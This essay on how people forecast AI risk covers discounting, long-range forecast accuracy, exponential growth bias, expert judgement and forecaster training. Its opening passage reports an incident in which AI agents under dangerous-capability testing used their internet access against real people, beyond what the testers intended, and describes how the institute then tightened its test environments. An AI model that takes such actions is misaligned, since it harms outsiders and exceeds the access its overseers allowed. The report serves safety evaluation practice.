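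AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) is unusually frank about what the institute had and hadn't foreseen. AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models, but didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It expected agents to download tools from the internet, and didn't anticipate that they would use their access against real people. It hadn't instructed them not to, because such an instruction hadn't seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as their developers intend.

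The earlier judgement may have been right for the earlier models, but applying it to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was a mistake. That model took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs. At that rate, someone watching ten runs live would have had about a 90% chance of seeing at least one such action. This figure assumes the runs were independent, which isn't quite true, because some agents found and used what others had left behind. Even so, a short supervised trial would probably have given the institute a much better forecast than its experience with older models did. The behaviour began on July 25, and general security monitoring caught it on July 28.

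Other tests might also have given a warning. Anthropic later found that Mythos 5 did unusually badly on tests of recklessness and willingness to probe boundaries. But Anthropic was looking for those traits because of what had happened, and it's much easier to choose the right test afterwards.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. By October 1, it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed their design, and it was ready to resume most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Staff must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 actions, said it would review how it assesses outside testers' requests for internet access or weaker safeguards.

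These changes also make AISI less reliant on forecasting how models will behave, because it now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Anthropic took the same approach with Opus 4. It has the same kind of drawback here, since testing an agent with restricted internet access may reveal less about what a real attacker could do.

### Incentives and deadlines

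Approvers often have something to gain from a low estimate of risk, but it's hard to find evidence that this changed a particular forecast. Lee and colleagues found that devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall (interval 2.4 to 14.6), after adjusting for clinical testing, year and medical specialty. They suggest that investors may be pushing these companies to launch sooner. That could be part of it, but the analysis didn't adjust for units sold or for whether the device included equipment. Devices with equipment have far more recalls, and many of the largest scanner makers are public companies.

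The evidence from AI companies is even weaker. Their short release schedules limit the tests they can run, but this doesn't show how much a deadline distorts the judgement of the people reading the results.

AI offers no case with both stated probabilities and a long record of outcomes, but the Space Shuttle does. After the Challenger disaster of 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported to the presidential commission that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. The shuttles flew 135 times and two were lost, or about 1 in 68. If the engineers' figure had been right, the chance of at least two losses would have been about 39%. Under the managers' figure it would have been about one in a million. Two losses are too few to establish the true rate, and the shuttle changed over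 30 years, but the managers' estimate remains implausible after any reasonable allowance for either. There is also direct evidence of pressure on the decision to launch Challenger. The night before its last flight, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The commission concluded that they had done so to accommodate a major customer.

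## The effects of delay and novelty on judgements of risk

The drawbacks of delaying an AI system's release usually appear at once, while the harms from releasing it may take months or years. An approver who releases a system too early for this reason may be giving a later harm less weight than the same harm today, or may be misjudging how likely it is. People often confuse these two errors because both can lead to the same decision.

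Suppose a system has a 10% chance of causing a $100 million loss in five years. One approver correctly estimates the chance at 10% but counts a dollar lost in five years as 50 cents. Another doesn't discount future losses but estimates the chance at 5%. Both act as if the expected loss were $5 million instead of $10 million. Scoring their forecasts would reveal the second approver's error but not the first approver's discounting, and better evidence about the system would correct only the wrong probability.

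### How a plan to keep testing can collapse before launch

Economists describe the weight that people give to later outcomes with a discount function. If an outcome of size A is t months away, its value now, V, is:

**exponential discounting: V = A ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ**

**hyperbolic discounting: V = A ÷ (1 + k × t)**

Both r and k measure impatience. Under exponential discounting, each month of delay reduces the remaining value by the same percentage, while under hyperbolic discounting the percentage shrinks as the delay grows. With k = 0.1, the first month reduces the value by 9%, and the thirteenth reduces what remains by about 4%.

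This difference can make an approver change sides. In an invented example, releasing a product on launch day is worth $8 million to the company. Releasing it after three more months of testing is worth $10 million, because the testing prevents costly failures. The table gives the value of each option in millions of dollars, with k = 0.1 and r = 5% a month:

| Months before launch day | Release on the day, hyperbolic | Test longer, hyperbolic | Release on the day, exponential | Test longer, exponential |
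|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.64 | **4.00** | 4.45 | **4.81** |
| 6 | 5.00 | **5.26** | 5.97 | **6.45** |
| 2 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 7.26 | **7.84** |
| 0 | **8.00** | 7.69 | 8.00 | **8.64** |

A year before launch, the hyperbolic approver plans to test longer. Two months before launch, the approver values testing longer and releasing equally, and on launch day the approver releases the product. The approver has learned nothing new, and their estimate of the chance of failure hasn't changed. The exponential approver never switches, because they always value longer testing 8% more than releasing.

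The obvious remedy is for a company to fix the tests and passing scores a year in advance, and allow changes only for new evidence. Similar commitments have helped people save for retirement. *Save More Tomorrow* (2004), by Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi, describes employees who agreed in advance to put part of their future pay rises into a pension. Their average saving rate rose from 3.5% of pay to 13.6% in 40 months. But these employees had chosen to join the scheme, and they weren't under pressure to launch a product, as an AI company may be.

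### How steeply people discount later deaths

For *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994), Maureen Cropper, Sema Aydede and Paul Portney asked about 3,000 US households to choose between programmes that would save lives now and programmes that would save lives later. The median respondent treated six lives saved in 25 years, or 45 saved in 100 years, as equal to one saved today. Given the 25-year answer, an exponential discounter would require 1,296 lives at 100 years, while a hyperbolic discounter would require 21. The median answer of 45 is much closer to the hyperbolic figure.

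These answers may also mix the two errors. Someone might choose the present programme because medicine could have solved the problem by the time the later one starts, which is a judgement of probability. Shane Frederick found in 2003 that how much people seemed to discount future lives depended heavily on how researchers asked the question, and that some versions produced hardly any discounting. David Hardisty and Elke Weber found in *Discounting Future Green* (2009) that people also tend to discount losses less steeply than gains, for both money and the environment. An approver who thinks of a harm as a loss may therefore discount it less than the profit from an early launch.

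All of this evidence comes from the public. Among professionals, the economist Martin Weitzman (2001) surveyed 2,160 economists, who recommended an average discount rate of about 4% a year for climate projects. Their advice on public policy doesn't show what they would do with a launch date approaching. No one has measured how steeply AI approvers discount.

### Accuracy over five, ten and 25 years

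Delay also makes probabilities harder to estimate. Long-range forecasts are difficult to study because many are too vague to score, as Open Philanthropy found when it looked at old ones. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* adds that forecasters rarely stated how confident they were.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, had a rare set of forecasts that they could score. In 1988 and 1997, 47 specialists and generalists estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The last outcomes came in during 2022:

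| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons:** share of cases that changed | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| Forecasters' Brier score | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Brier score from always giving that share | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| **Borders:** share of cases that changed | 10% | 13% | 23% |
| Forecasters' Brier score | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Brier score from always giving that share | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

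The forecasters' error scores more than doubled between 5 and 25 years, partly because more happens in 25 years, so there is more to get wrong. Comparing the scores with the base rate allows for this. At ten years, the forecasters' error was about 44% lower than the base rate's for weapons and 36% lower for borders. At 25 years, it was only about 30% lower for weapons and 12% lower for borders. The five-year figure for weapons means little because only one of the 42 cases changed. The base rates also had an unfair advantage, because nobody in 1997 could have known how many borders would move.

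Long-range forecasts of AI risk probably lose accuracy much faster than the forecasts Tetlock and colleagues studied. The researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly, while AI companies replace their leading models within months. The forecasters also spent only about a minute on each country and answered on a scale with steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. More time and a finer scale might have improved their scores.

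The study also tested whether people's answers for different periods fit together. If the chance of an event in one period is f and stays the same, the chance of at least one event in T periods is:

**P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ**

If the rate of risk stays constant, a 20% chance in five years becomes 36% in ten and 67% in 25. Most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years gave later figures below what a constant rate implies. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that these people stayed too close to their first number. If the same is true for AI, an overseer who is accurate about the coming year would still underestimate the risk over the product's lifetime.

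But the formula assumes that the risk per period is known. Suppose an overseer puts the five-year risk at 20% because there is a one-in-five chance that a model has a dangerous capability, which somebody would then certainly exploit within five years. If the model lacks the capability, nothing happens, however long it is used. The 25-year risk is therefore also 20%, not the 67% that the formula gives. An overseer who estimates risk over several years should explain how much of it depends on a single unknown fact.

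### A date that moved 13 years in one

Surveys asking AI researchers when machines will outdo people at every task show how unstable long-range forecasts can be. The respondents had published in the field, so they resemble the specialists a regulator might consult more than the people who approve releases.

| Year of survey | Even chance that machines do every task better and more cheaply |
|---|---|
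| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2047 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI researchers' forecast date for machines outperforming humans at every task hardly moved in six years, then came 13 years closer in one. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys, and it is sensible to change a forecast after surprising news. Oddly, though, the dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year closer on average, and 11 moved further away. Smaller shifts would be expected because most of those tasks were less than ten years off, but the 13-year shift was also much larger as a share of the remaining time.

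The 2023 answers contradicted one another too. When the survey asked about all occupations instead of all tasks, the even-chance date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for all tasks. Slight differences in the questions' wording and context hardly explain that gap. The answers also depended on how the survey asked about all tasks. The even chance was 17 years away when respondents named a year for a given probability, but 34 years away when they gave a probability for a given year. That difference is larger than the shift between surveys that made the news. Even 34 years was sooner than the 2022 survey's combined figure of 37, so the shift was real.

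The method of combining answers also matters. According to *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), the analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then merge the curves, and both steps involve judgement. In a separate survey for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Baobao Zhang and colleagues questioned a small group of the 2016 respondents again in 2019. The group's forecast moved in the other direction, from 2062 to 2076, though chance could explain the change.

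Some forecast dates move later because people keep predicting that an event is the same number of years away. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared forecasts from 2016 and 2022 for 32 milestones and found that the median date had moved three years later. It would have moved six years if researchers had kept answering "about six years from now". This habit makes discounting worse, because an approver who always sees a harm as six years away always discounts it as distant and never reaches the point of preparing for it.

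The Forecasting Research Institute removed one source of instability by surveying the same people twice. In mid-2025 and again nine months later, 264 members of its expert panel and superforecaster group rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale. The experts' average rose by 0.20 points and the superforecasters' by 0.39, while 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. Stable answers aren't necessarily accurate, and these can't be scored until 2040.

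### When discounting a distant harm is reasonable

If forecasts are this unreliable, an approver has some reason to give distant harms less weight. Later events may make a forecast irrelevant, for example if the company withdraws the product or somebody finds a fix. If the chance of this is h each year, a forecast of harm t years away still applies with probability (1 − h)ᵗ. Weighting harms by this probability has the same form as exponential discounting, even though the approver isn't impatient.

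An approver usually doesn't know h and has to average over its possible values. Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that, for one natural distribution of h, this averaging gives exactly the hyperbolic formula. So an approver who appears to discount hyperbolically may just be unsure how long the forecast will stay relevant.

That doesn't justify the approver's change of mind on launch day. Suppose the approver discounted only for fear that something would derail the plan. After a year in which nothing did, they should lower their estimate of that danger. Under Sozou's assumptions, k should fall from 0.1 to about 0.045. On launch day, longer testing would then be worth $8.8 million and immediate release $8 million, the same 10% advantage for testing as a year earlier.

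A forecast's unreliability is not a reason to lower it. An overseer who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19% faces an average risk of 10%, the same as an overseer who is sure of 10%. The uncertainty should affect the choice of precautions more than the estimate of the risk. It favours precautions that the company can reverse or that help against many different harms. Waiting for better evidence makes sense if safeguards are quick to build and the harm can be undone. If a safeguard takes two years to build, somebody has to decide using the current forecast, even if it is poor.

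People tend to underestimate how long projects take. *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Davies and Roy-Stang, 2025) recommends listing at least five similar past projects and using their median duration, or doubling the first estimate if that isn't possible. Approvers who underestimate how long safeguards will take, and also expect a capability later than it arrives, are more likely to have the safeguards ready too late.

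### Growth that looks slow at first

One cause of bad long-range forecasts is *exponential growth bias*, the tendency to expect something that keeps doubling to grow by equal steps. Suppose the longest task an AI system can complete starts at one hour and doubles every seven months. After 35 months it will be 32 hours, but someone who saw the first doubling and expected another hour every seven months would forecast six.

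Experiments during the COVID-19 pandemic measured the bias. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, people estimated future infections from either a daily growth rate or the equivalent doubling time:

| Speed of growth | Correct answer | Median, given the growth rate | Median, given the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day, or doubling in 8 days | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 26% a day, or doubling in 3 days | about 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |

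With the faster growth, 90% of those given the rate guessed too low, compared with 67% of those given the doubling time. People were even worse at judging the benefit of slowing the spread from 26% to 9% a day. This would have avoided about 985,000 infections, but the two groups' median guesses were 8,600 and 82,000. If overseers think the same way, they will undervalue measures that slow the growth of a harm.

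Education doesn't remove exponential growth bias. Studies cited in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* found it in people with advanced training in mathematics. *Is my visualization better than yours?* states that government officials also misjudged the pandemic's growth, but this is weaker evidence than the experiments because officials may have had other reasons for responding slowly. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that policymakers risk making the same mistake about AI, but it doesn't measure whether they do.

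The forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected in spring 2026 allow a rough check for exponential growth bias. Superforecasters expected AI's 80% time horizon to grow from 1.5 hours in April to 3.5 hours by the end of the year. If it kept growing by the same number of hours each month, it would reach eight hours in the second half of 2028, and they predicted 2028. This fits exponential growth bias well, although medians can't show how any one person reasoned. The experts predicted 2030, which is later than even linear growth would give, so the bias alone can't explain the slowdown they expected.

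Expecting a slowdown can be reasonable, since many kinds of growth follow an S-curve, which looks exponential until it bends. In February, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted such a curve to METR's data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* and found that the bend had already passed. METR's later measurements are evidence against this, because they have risen faster than the old trend. Ge and colleagues said they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make their own forecast. Their warning still holds, because you can't tell from the early part of an S-curve where it will bend.

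Several cheap remedies reduced the bias in experiments:

- Stating the doubling time instead of the growth rate, as in the table above.
- Showing past figures as numbers instead of a graph, which Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020) tested in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures* with online workers from many countries.
- Giving a three-sentence instruction not to assume steady growth, or asking for four intermediate estimates before the final one. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* found that each of these helped.
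- Giving a single short lesson, which worked for German students in Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*.

Knowing that people underestimate exponential growth is not enough to prevent the error. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, at least 83% of people asked about case numbers believed that others would guess too low, but they guessed too low themselves. Although none of these experiments involved forecasts about AI, there is no harm in an evaluator reporting that a score "doubles every seven months" and asking the release committee to write down its forecast for each of the next four half-years.

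### Dread, liking and missing records

Novelty can make the risks of a new technology seem either larger or smaller, and better arithmetic can't fix this. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic summarised studies in which people rated dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power. Two groups of traits explained much of the pattern in the ratings. *Dread* covers harms that people find catastrophic, deadly and outside their control. *Unknown risk* covers hazards that are new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to take effect. Dread was more closely linked to how risky people thought a hazard was. People can therefore find a delayed harm more mysterious and still give it less weight.

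In Slovic's well-known comparison of laypeople and experts, members of the League of Women Voters and a group of students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts in risk assessment ranked it 20th. The experts' ratings mostly followed the number of deaths per year. But there were only 15 experts, and yearly deaths are a poor guide to the risk of a technology whose worst accident hasn't happened yet. The studies also compared average ratings across hazards, which are much weaker evidence of why one person is more worried than another.

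People tend to judge a technology less risky when they like it, which is the opposite of dread's effect. The *affect heuristic* is the habit of judging how risky something is by how one feels about it. Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues tested it in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). When they told people that a technology such as nuclear power had large benefits, many also judged it less risky, although they had learned nothing about its risks. Time pressure strengthened the link between high perceived benefit and low perceived risk. Slovic and colleagues also found signs of the heuristic in British toxicologists judging chemicals, so professional training doesn't prevent it.

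For a new system there may also be no base rate. One old formula for this situation is Laplace's rule of succession. If s of n comparable systems had an incident, the chance for the next one is:

**(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)**

After 100 systems without an incident, Laplace's rule of succession gives about a 1% chance that the next one will cause an incident. After three systems it gives 20%, and with no comparable systems it gives 50%, which is absurdly high for most disasters. With so little data, the answer depends almost entirely on the starting assumption, so an overseer has to choose a wider group of systems to compare with. For a new diagnostic tool, the recall record of earlier AI medical devices is a decent start. For a model that can run a company's computers unsupervised, reasonable people could choose very different groups.

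The strongest influence probably depends on who is judging and what the harm is like. Dread is likely to dominate for outsiders who imagine a vivid catastrophe that they can't prevent, such as an engineered pandemic. It will probably also have some influence on a regulator who answers to a frightened public. Liking is likely to dominate among people who build the system, use it every day and have to decide quickly, which describes many release committees. The lack of a record of past harm is likely to matter most for harms that are neither vivid nor familiar. If a company acts only on documented harm, it treats a risk without a record as zero. The same committee could then overestimate the risk of a pandemic and underestimate a slow loss of skill among its customers' staff. These predictions come from research on other technologies and need testing on AI approvers.

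Recent studies of AI measure familiarity only indirectly, and their results are mixed on whether people fear what they know less well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, 57.5% of AI experts expected AI's overall effect on the US over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 42.0% of the public. But superforecasters, who are mostly not AI specialists, were the most positive, at 69.8%. Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025) that people who understood AI less were more willing to use it, apparently because it seemed magical to them.

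Warnings have had clearer effects. In three experiments with 10,800 people, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed some participants news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Those participants became more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about present harms such as bias. Every group worried much more about present harms than about distant catastrophes. But the experiments measured concern, which depends on both how much people care about an outcome and how likely they think it is, so they can't show whether people cared less about catastrophes because they were distant or thought them unlikely.

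Seeing a headline once also differs from working with a system for months. People come to like many things just from repeated exposure, and a team that has used a model daily for six months may see it as safer for that reason alone. This effect isn't certain, though, because beginners in the Active Site trial who worked with AI models for weeks came to see them as less helpful.

### What lists of biases can and can't explain

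Davies and Roy-Stang review about 20 biases that could distort judgements about AI, several of which concern delay or novelty. People may underestimate an unprecedented disaster because they can't remember one, or assume that things will go on as normal despite warnings. They also tend to give too little weight to base rates, even when given them. Davies and Roy-Stang also report that people pay less attention to the size of a harm when it feels close. This suggests, contrary to the usual account of delay, that an approver might compare a thousand deaths with a million more sensibly when both are years away.

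The review is useful for suggesting experiments, but most of its applications to AI are hypotheses still to be tested. Some of the biases it lists would also raise perceived risk while others would lower it. Headlines about killer robots could make AI seem more dangerous than it is, and years of smooth operation could make it seem safer than it is. With 20 biases to choose from, one can explain any mistake afterwards, so the list can't show whether overseers' forecasts are too high or too low overall.

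Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, argue that organisations tend to underestimate AI risks. They point to optimism, pressure for quick launches, and failures such as Zillow's home-pricing algorithm, which led to losses of $304 million. The argument is plausible, but they chose these cases because the systems had failed. A fair count would also include systems that companies expected to fail but that worked, and systems they never released.

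Their proposed remedy is to replace a single guess about likelihood with 64 observable factors. To judge the risk of a biased decision, for example, an assessor checks whether anyone has tested for bias, how varied the affected people are, and whether the kind of use is new. Recording novelty as a fact seems better than letting it produce a vague feeling of danger or excitement. But the assessor still has to decide how much a new use should raise the estimate, and can't settle that from records if the system has no predecessors.

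## What expertise and training add to accuracy

An organisation with poor risk forecasts can change who makes them or train its current forecasters. Which one helps depends on which skill is missing. *Subject knowledge* is what a virologist knows about viruses. *System knowledge* is what a tester learns from weeks with one model, such as which requests it mishandles. *Probability skill* is the ability to turn knowledge into probabilities that match how often events happen. A virologist may know every step of making a virus and still be unsure whether "a beginner might manage it" should mean 5% or 40%.

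### Political experts and weather forecasters

The best-known test of whether subject knowledge improves forecasts is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political experts. According to *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026), the study grew out of Tetlock's observation in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going and what would come next.

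Over about twenty years, Tetlock collected some 82,000 estimates of the chances of future events from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Most questions had three possible answers, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported that the experts did little better than someone who gave each answer an equal chance, and worse than simple statistical rules. About 15% of the events they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not happen.

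Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own field than outside it. Undergraduates given only a short briefing did much worse than specialists in either case, so knowledge improved accuracy up to about the level of a serious newspaper reader and added little after that. Experts who explained everything with one big theory were less accurate than those who drew on several.

These people resemble the outside advisers whom an approver might consult. Expertise could still matter more for AI than for politics. Most educated people have followed politics for years, while few know much about how AI models work. AI also offers generalists fewer past cases for estimating a base rate. But parts of a risk forecast are political questions, such as whether anyone attempts an attack and how a government responds, and machine learning researchers do not know more about these than other people do.

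Experts in some other fields forecast very well. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that it requires a problem that follows regular patterns and long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Weather forecasting meets both conditions. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler showed in the 1970s that when American forecasters gave a 70% chance of rain, it rained about 70% of the time.

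Doctors in a 1981 study by Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead were much less accurate than weather forecasters. Of the patients with a cough whom they judged nearly 90% likely to have pneumonia, only about 20% had it. Some of this overestimation may have been deliberate caution, since missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. But the doctors also got slower and less complete feedback than weather forecasters, who can see the next day whether they were right.

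Overseers of AI get very different amounts of feedback. An evaluator who predicts test scores can check them within hours. A radiologist can learn from hundreds of scans a year if somebody tells them which readings were wrong. If one in 100 models causes a serious incident, a committee that approves six models a year will wait about 17 years, on average, for its first incident. By then it will be approving very different models, so any patterns it could have learned from may no longer hold.

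### What an hour of training did

The largest trials of probability training came from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams competed to forecast events such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers helped lead. In *Forecasting tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) attributed its success to training, teamwork, grouping the best forecasters together and better ways of combining forecasts.

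The project randomly assigned volunteers to get training or none. The lessons took less than an hour and covered:

- finding comparable past cases and starting from their base rate
- averaging independent estimates
- revising a forecast by as much as new evidence warrants
- using statistical models, and knowing their limits
- recognising common biases.

In the first year, a separate group instead learned to think through scenarios by questioning their assumptions and working out the best and worst cases.

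| Year | Trained forecasters | Untrained forecasters | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12, probability lessons | 119 | 152 | 10% |
| 2011–12, scenario lessons | 113 | 152 | 11% |
| 2012–13 | 205 | 194 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 97 | 116 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 131 | 102 | 7% |

None of these gains is likely to be due to chance, although the last two are less certain (p = 0.02 and 0.03). The gains are modest, but still worthwhile for an hour's work. Improving a Brier score of 0.20 by 10% is about the same as forecasting 58% instead of 55% for every event that happened.

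It's less clear why the training worked. The scenario lessons were about as effective as the probability lessons, and the untrained group got no lesson, so some of the benefit may have come from getting any lesson. In two of the four years, trained forecasters also seem to have done better partly because they made more forecasts on each question. In the last year, trained forecasters recorded which principles they had used. Their forecasts tended to be better when they had looked for comparable cases, while the political science lessons that the project had added showed no benefit. But forecasters chose which principles to use, and questions with obvious precedents may be easier to forecast.

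People who had taken part in the project in an earlier year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers. Those who made more forecasts per question were more accurate, partly because the project averaged each person's score over every day a question was open, so anyone who kept updating benefited from late news.

Choosing good forecasters had a more striking effect. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. That comparison does not cover calibration. The project had also put its superforecasters into teams together, so the gap reflects the benefit of working with other strong forecasters as well as individual talent. An employer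 who wanted to copy the method would first need many scored forecasts from each candidate.

### Whether the training would help AI overseers

No published trial appears to have given this training to AI evaluators, auditors or officials and then scored their risk forecasts. The closest studies taught people about GPT-3.5's weaknesses or helped them list harms, and neither measured whether people got better at estimating how likely a harm was.

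Training may make these forecasts more accurate. Collins's *Better forecasting* describes the Good Judgment Project's lessons as a rare exception among attempts to train people out of their biases, most of which have shown little effect on decisions. The project's volunteers were also more like professionals than the students in most psychology experiments are. Their average age was 41, and about two-thirds had postgraduate education.

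But the lesson that seemed to help most was to look for comparable cases, and a new kind of AI system may have none. The training also worked partly by making people less overconfident, which usually means moving forecasts away from 0% and 100%. This helps someone who says 95% too often, but it could lead an overseer who correctly puts a rare harm at 0.5% to raise the forecast to 5%, ten times too high. The tournament's scores wouldn't show whether training causes this mistake, because errors among very small probabilities barely change the Brier score.

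In the tournament, the gap between trained and untrained forecasters was about 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size among overseers, a trial would need about 45 to 180 people in each group, each answering dozens of questions. No release committee is that big, so several companies and regulators would have to take part. The questions could cover test scores, reported incidents and other evaluators' test results, all of which would be known within months.

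### Experts and superforecasters on AI

Several studies have compared how groups with different knowledge answer the same questions about AI. One of them, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, groups people by what they expected of AI rather than by profession.

| Forecast | Who did better | By how much | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four AI results in the 2022 tournament | Domain experts | Gave the results 24.6% on average, against 9.7% from superforecasters | Weak: the four results are closely related |
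| Beginners' success in the laboratory with AI models | Superforecasters | Median 16%, against 40% from virologists; result 5.2% | Weak: p = 0.24 against all the experts |
| AI's effect on experienced developers' speed | The developers | 24% less time, against 38–39% from outside experts; result 19% more | Not tested, and every group got the direction wrong |
| AI progress during 2025 | People expecting human-level AI after 2030 | Slightly | Not significant |
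| Longest task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Neither | 3.5 hours from superforecasters, 3.4 from experts | Year not over |

Across all 38 resolved questions in the 2022 tournament, the gap between the most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations, which the Forecasting Research Institute found could be due to chance. So neither subject experts nor people with strong forecasting records are clearly more accurate about AI. Neither group is always more cautious, either. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in 2022, but superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks sooner than experts did in the institute's spring 2026 survey.

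The labels "expert" and "superforecaster" describe the groups in the 2022 tournament only roughly. Some participants complained afterwards that many of the superforecasters put in little effort, and that some forecasters gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is logically impossible. These complaints are anecdotal. The experts were also an unusual group, since about 42% of them had attended effective altruist meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common among effective altruists, so a difference between the two groups may reflect their social circles as much as their expertise.

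### What insiders can see and what they may want to see

People inside AI companies know the most about their systems because they work with models months before anyone else. OpenAI's staff, for example, anticipated the 2025 rise in the company's biological risk rating better than outside forecasters did.

The size of this advantage is uncertain. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* measures it in months of lead over the public, and says a two-month lead matters more when AI is improving faster. It also notes that employees don't have access to all the private information that bears on risk. Someone at one company can't see its competitors' unreleased models, for example. A few months' warning is very useful to an approver who has to prepare safeguards, but it adds little to a forecast for 2040.

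Surveys have not found that working in the industry changes people's forecasts much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists. Murphy and colleagues' panel includes technical staff from leading AI companies, but "industry professionals" is a broader group, and employees may not use confidential information when answering a survey. The companies' leaders, however, expect much faster progress than the median expert. Progress since then has mostly been faster than the experts forecast, which counts in the leaders' favour.

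Insiders can also wrongly assume that other workplaces resemble their own. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That autumn, he said this was true at Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with, but it was far from true of software in general. A forecast of N, what people do with a system, has to account for people outside the company.

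In a well-known result, the Good Judgment Project's combined forecasts from amateurs were more accurate than those from a prediction market for US intelligence analysts, who could see classified information. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin argued in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022) that much of the gap came from how the project combined its forecasts. When both groups used prediction markets, they were about equally accurate. Classified information therefore gave the analysts no obvious advantage on these questions, though secret information about an unreleased AI model may be more useful than secret information about foreign politics.

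Insiders' forecasts may be biased because their salaries, shares and friendships depend on the company, and because some people who think the risks are unacceptable leave or never join. There is little direct evidence that this distorts AI forecasts, but there is a good parallel in finance. Hsiou-wei Lin and Maureen McNichols (1998) found that analysts whose banks had helped a company to sell its shares gave more favourable recommendations and long-term growth forecasts for it than independent analysts did. Their forecasts of the company's next earnings, which could be checked much sooner, were generally no higher.

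If AI companies are similar, insiders should be most reliable on next month's test scores and least reliable on distant harms. Their incentives may also lead them to overestimate capabilities, which help sell the product, and underestimate harms, which would delay it.

The value of better information can be weighed against a shared bias. If forecasts of a test score all lean the same way by b points and otherwise scatter around that with standard deviation σ, then:

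**average squared error = b² + σ²**

Suppose outsiders' forecasts have no shared bias but scatter by 20 points, while insiders' forecasts scatter by only 8. A single insider will be more accurate than a single outsider unless the insiders' shared bias is more than about 18 points. If a company averages ten independent forecasts from each group, most of the scatter cancels but the bias doesn't, so a bias of 6 points is enough to make the outsiders more accurate. An approver with one trusted colleague should probably listen to that colleague, but one with a whole department of colleagues gains more by adding outsiders who have seen the test results.

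### Testing the person who decides

An approver can have excellent advisers and still not understand their advice. In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues proposed that approvers should have to demonstrate their understanding before deciding. They worry that companies now decide in a hurry, and that AI-written safety documents can look coherent even if nobody at the company really understands them.

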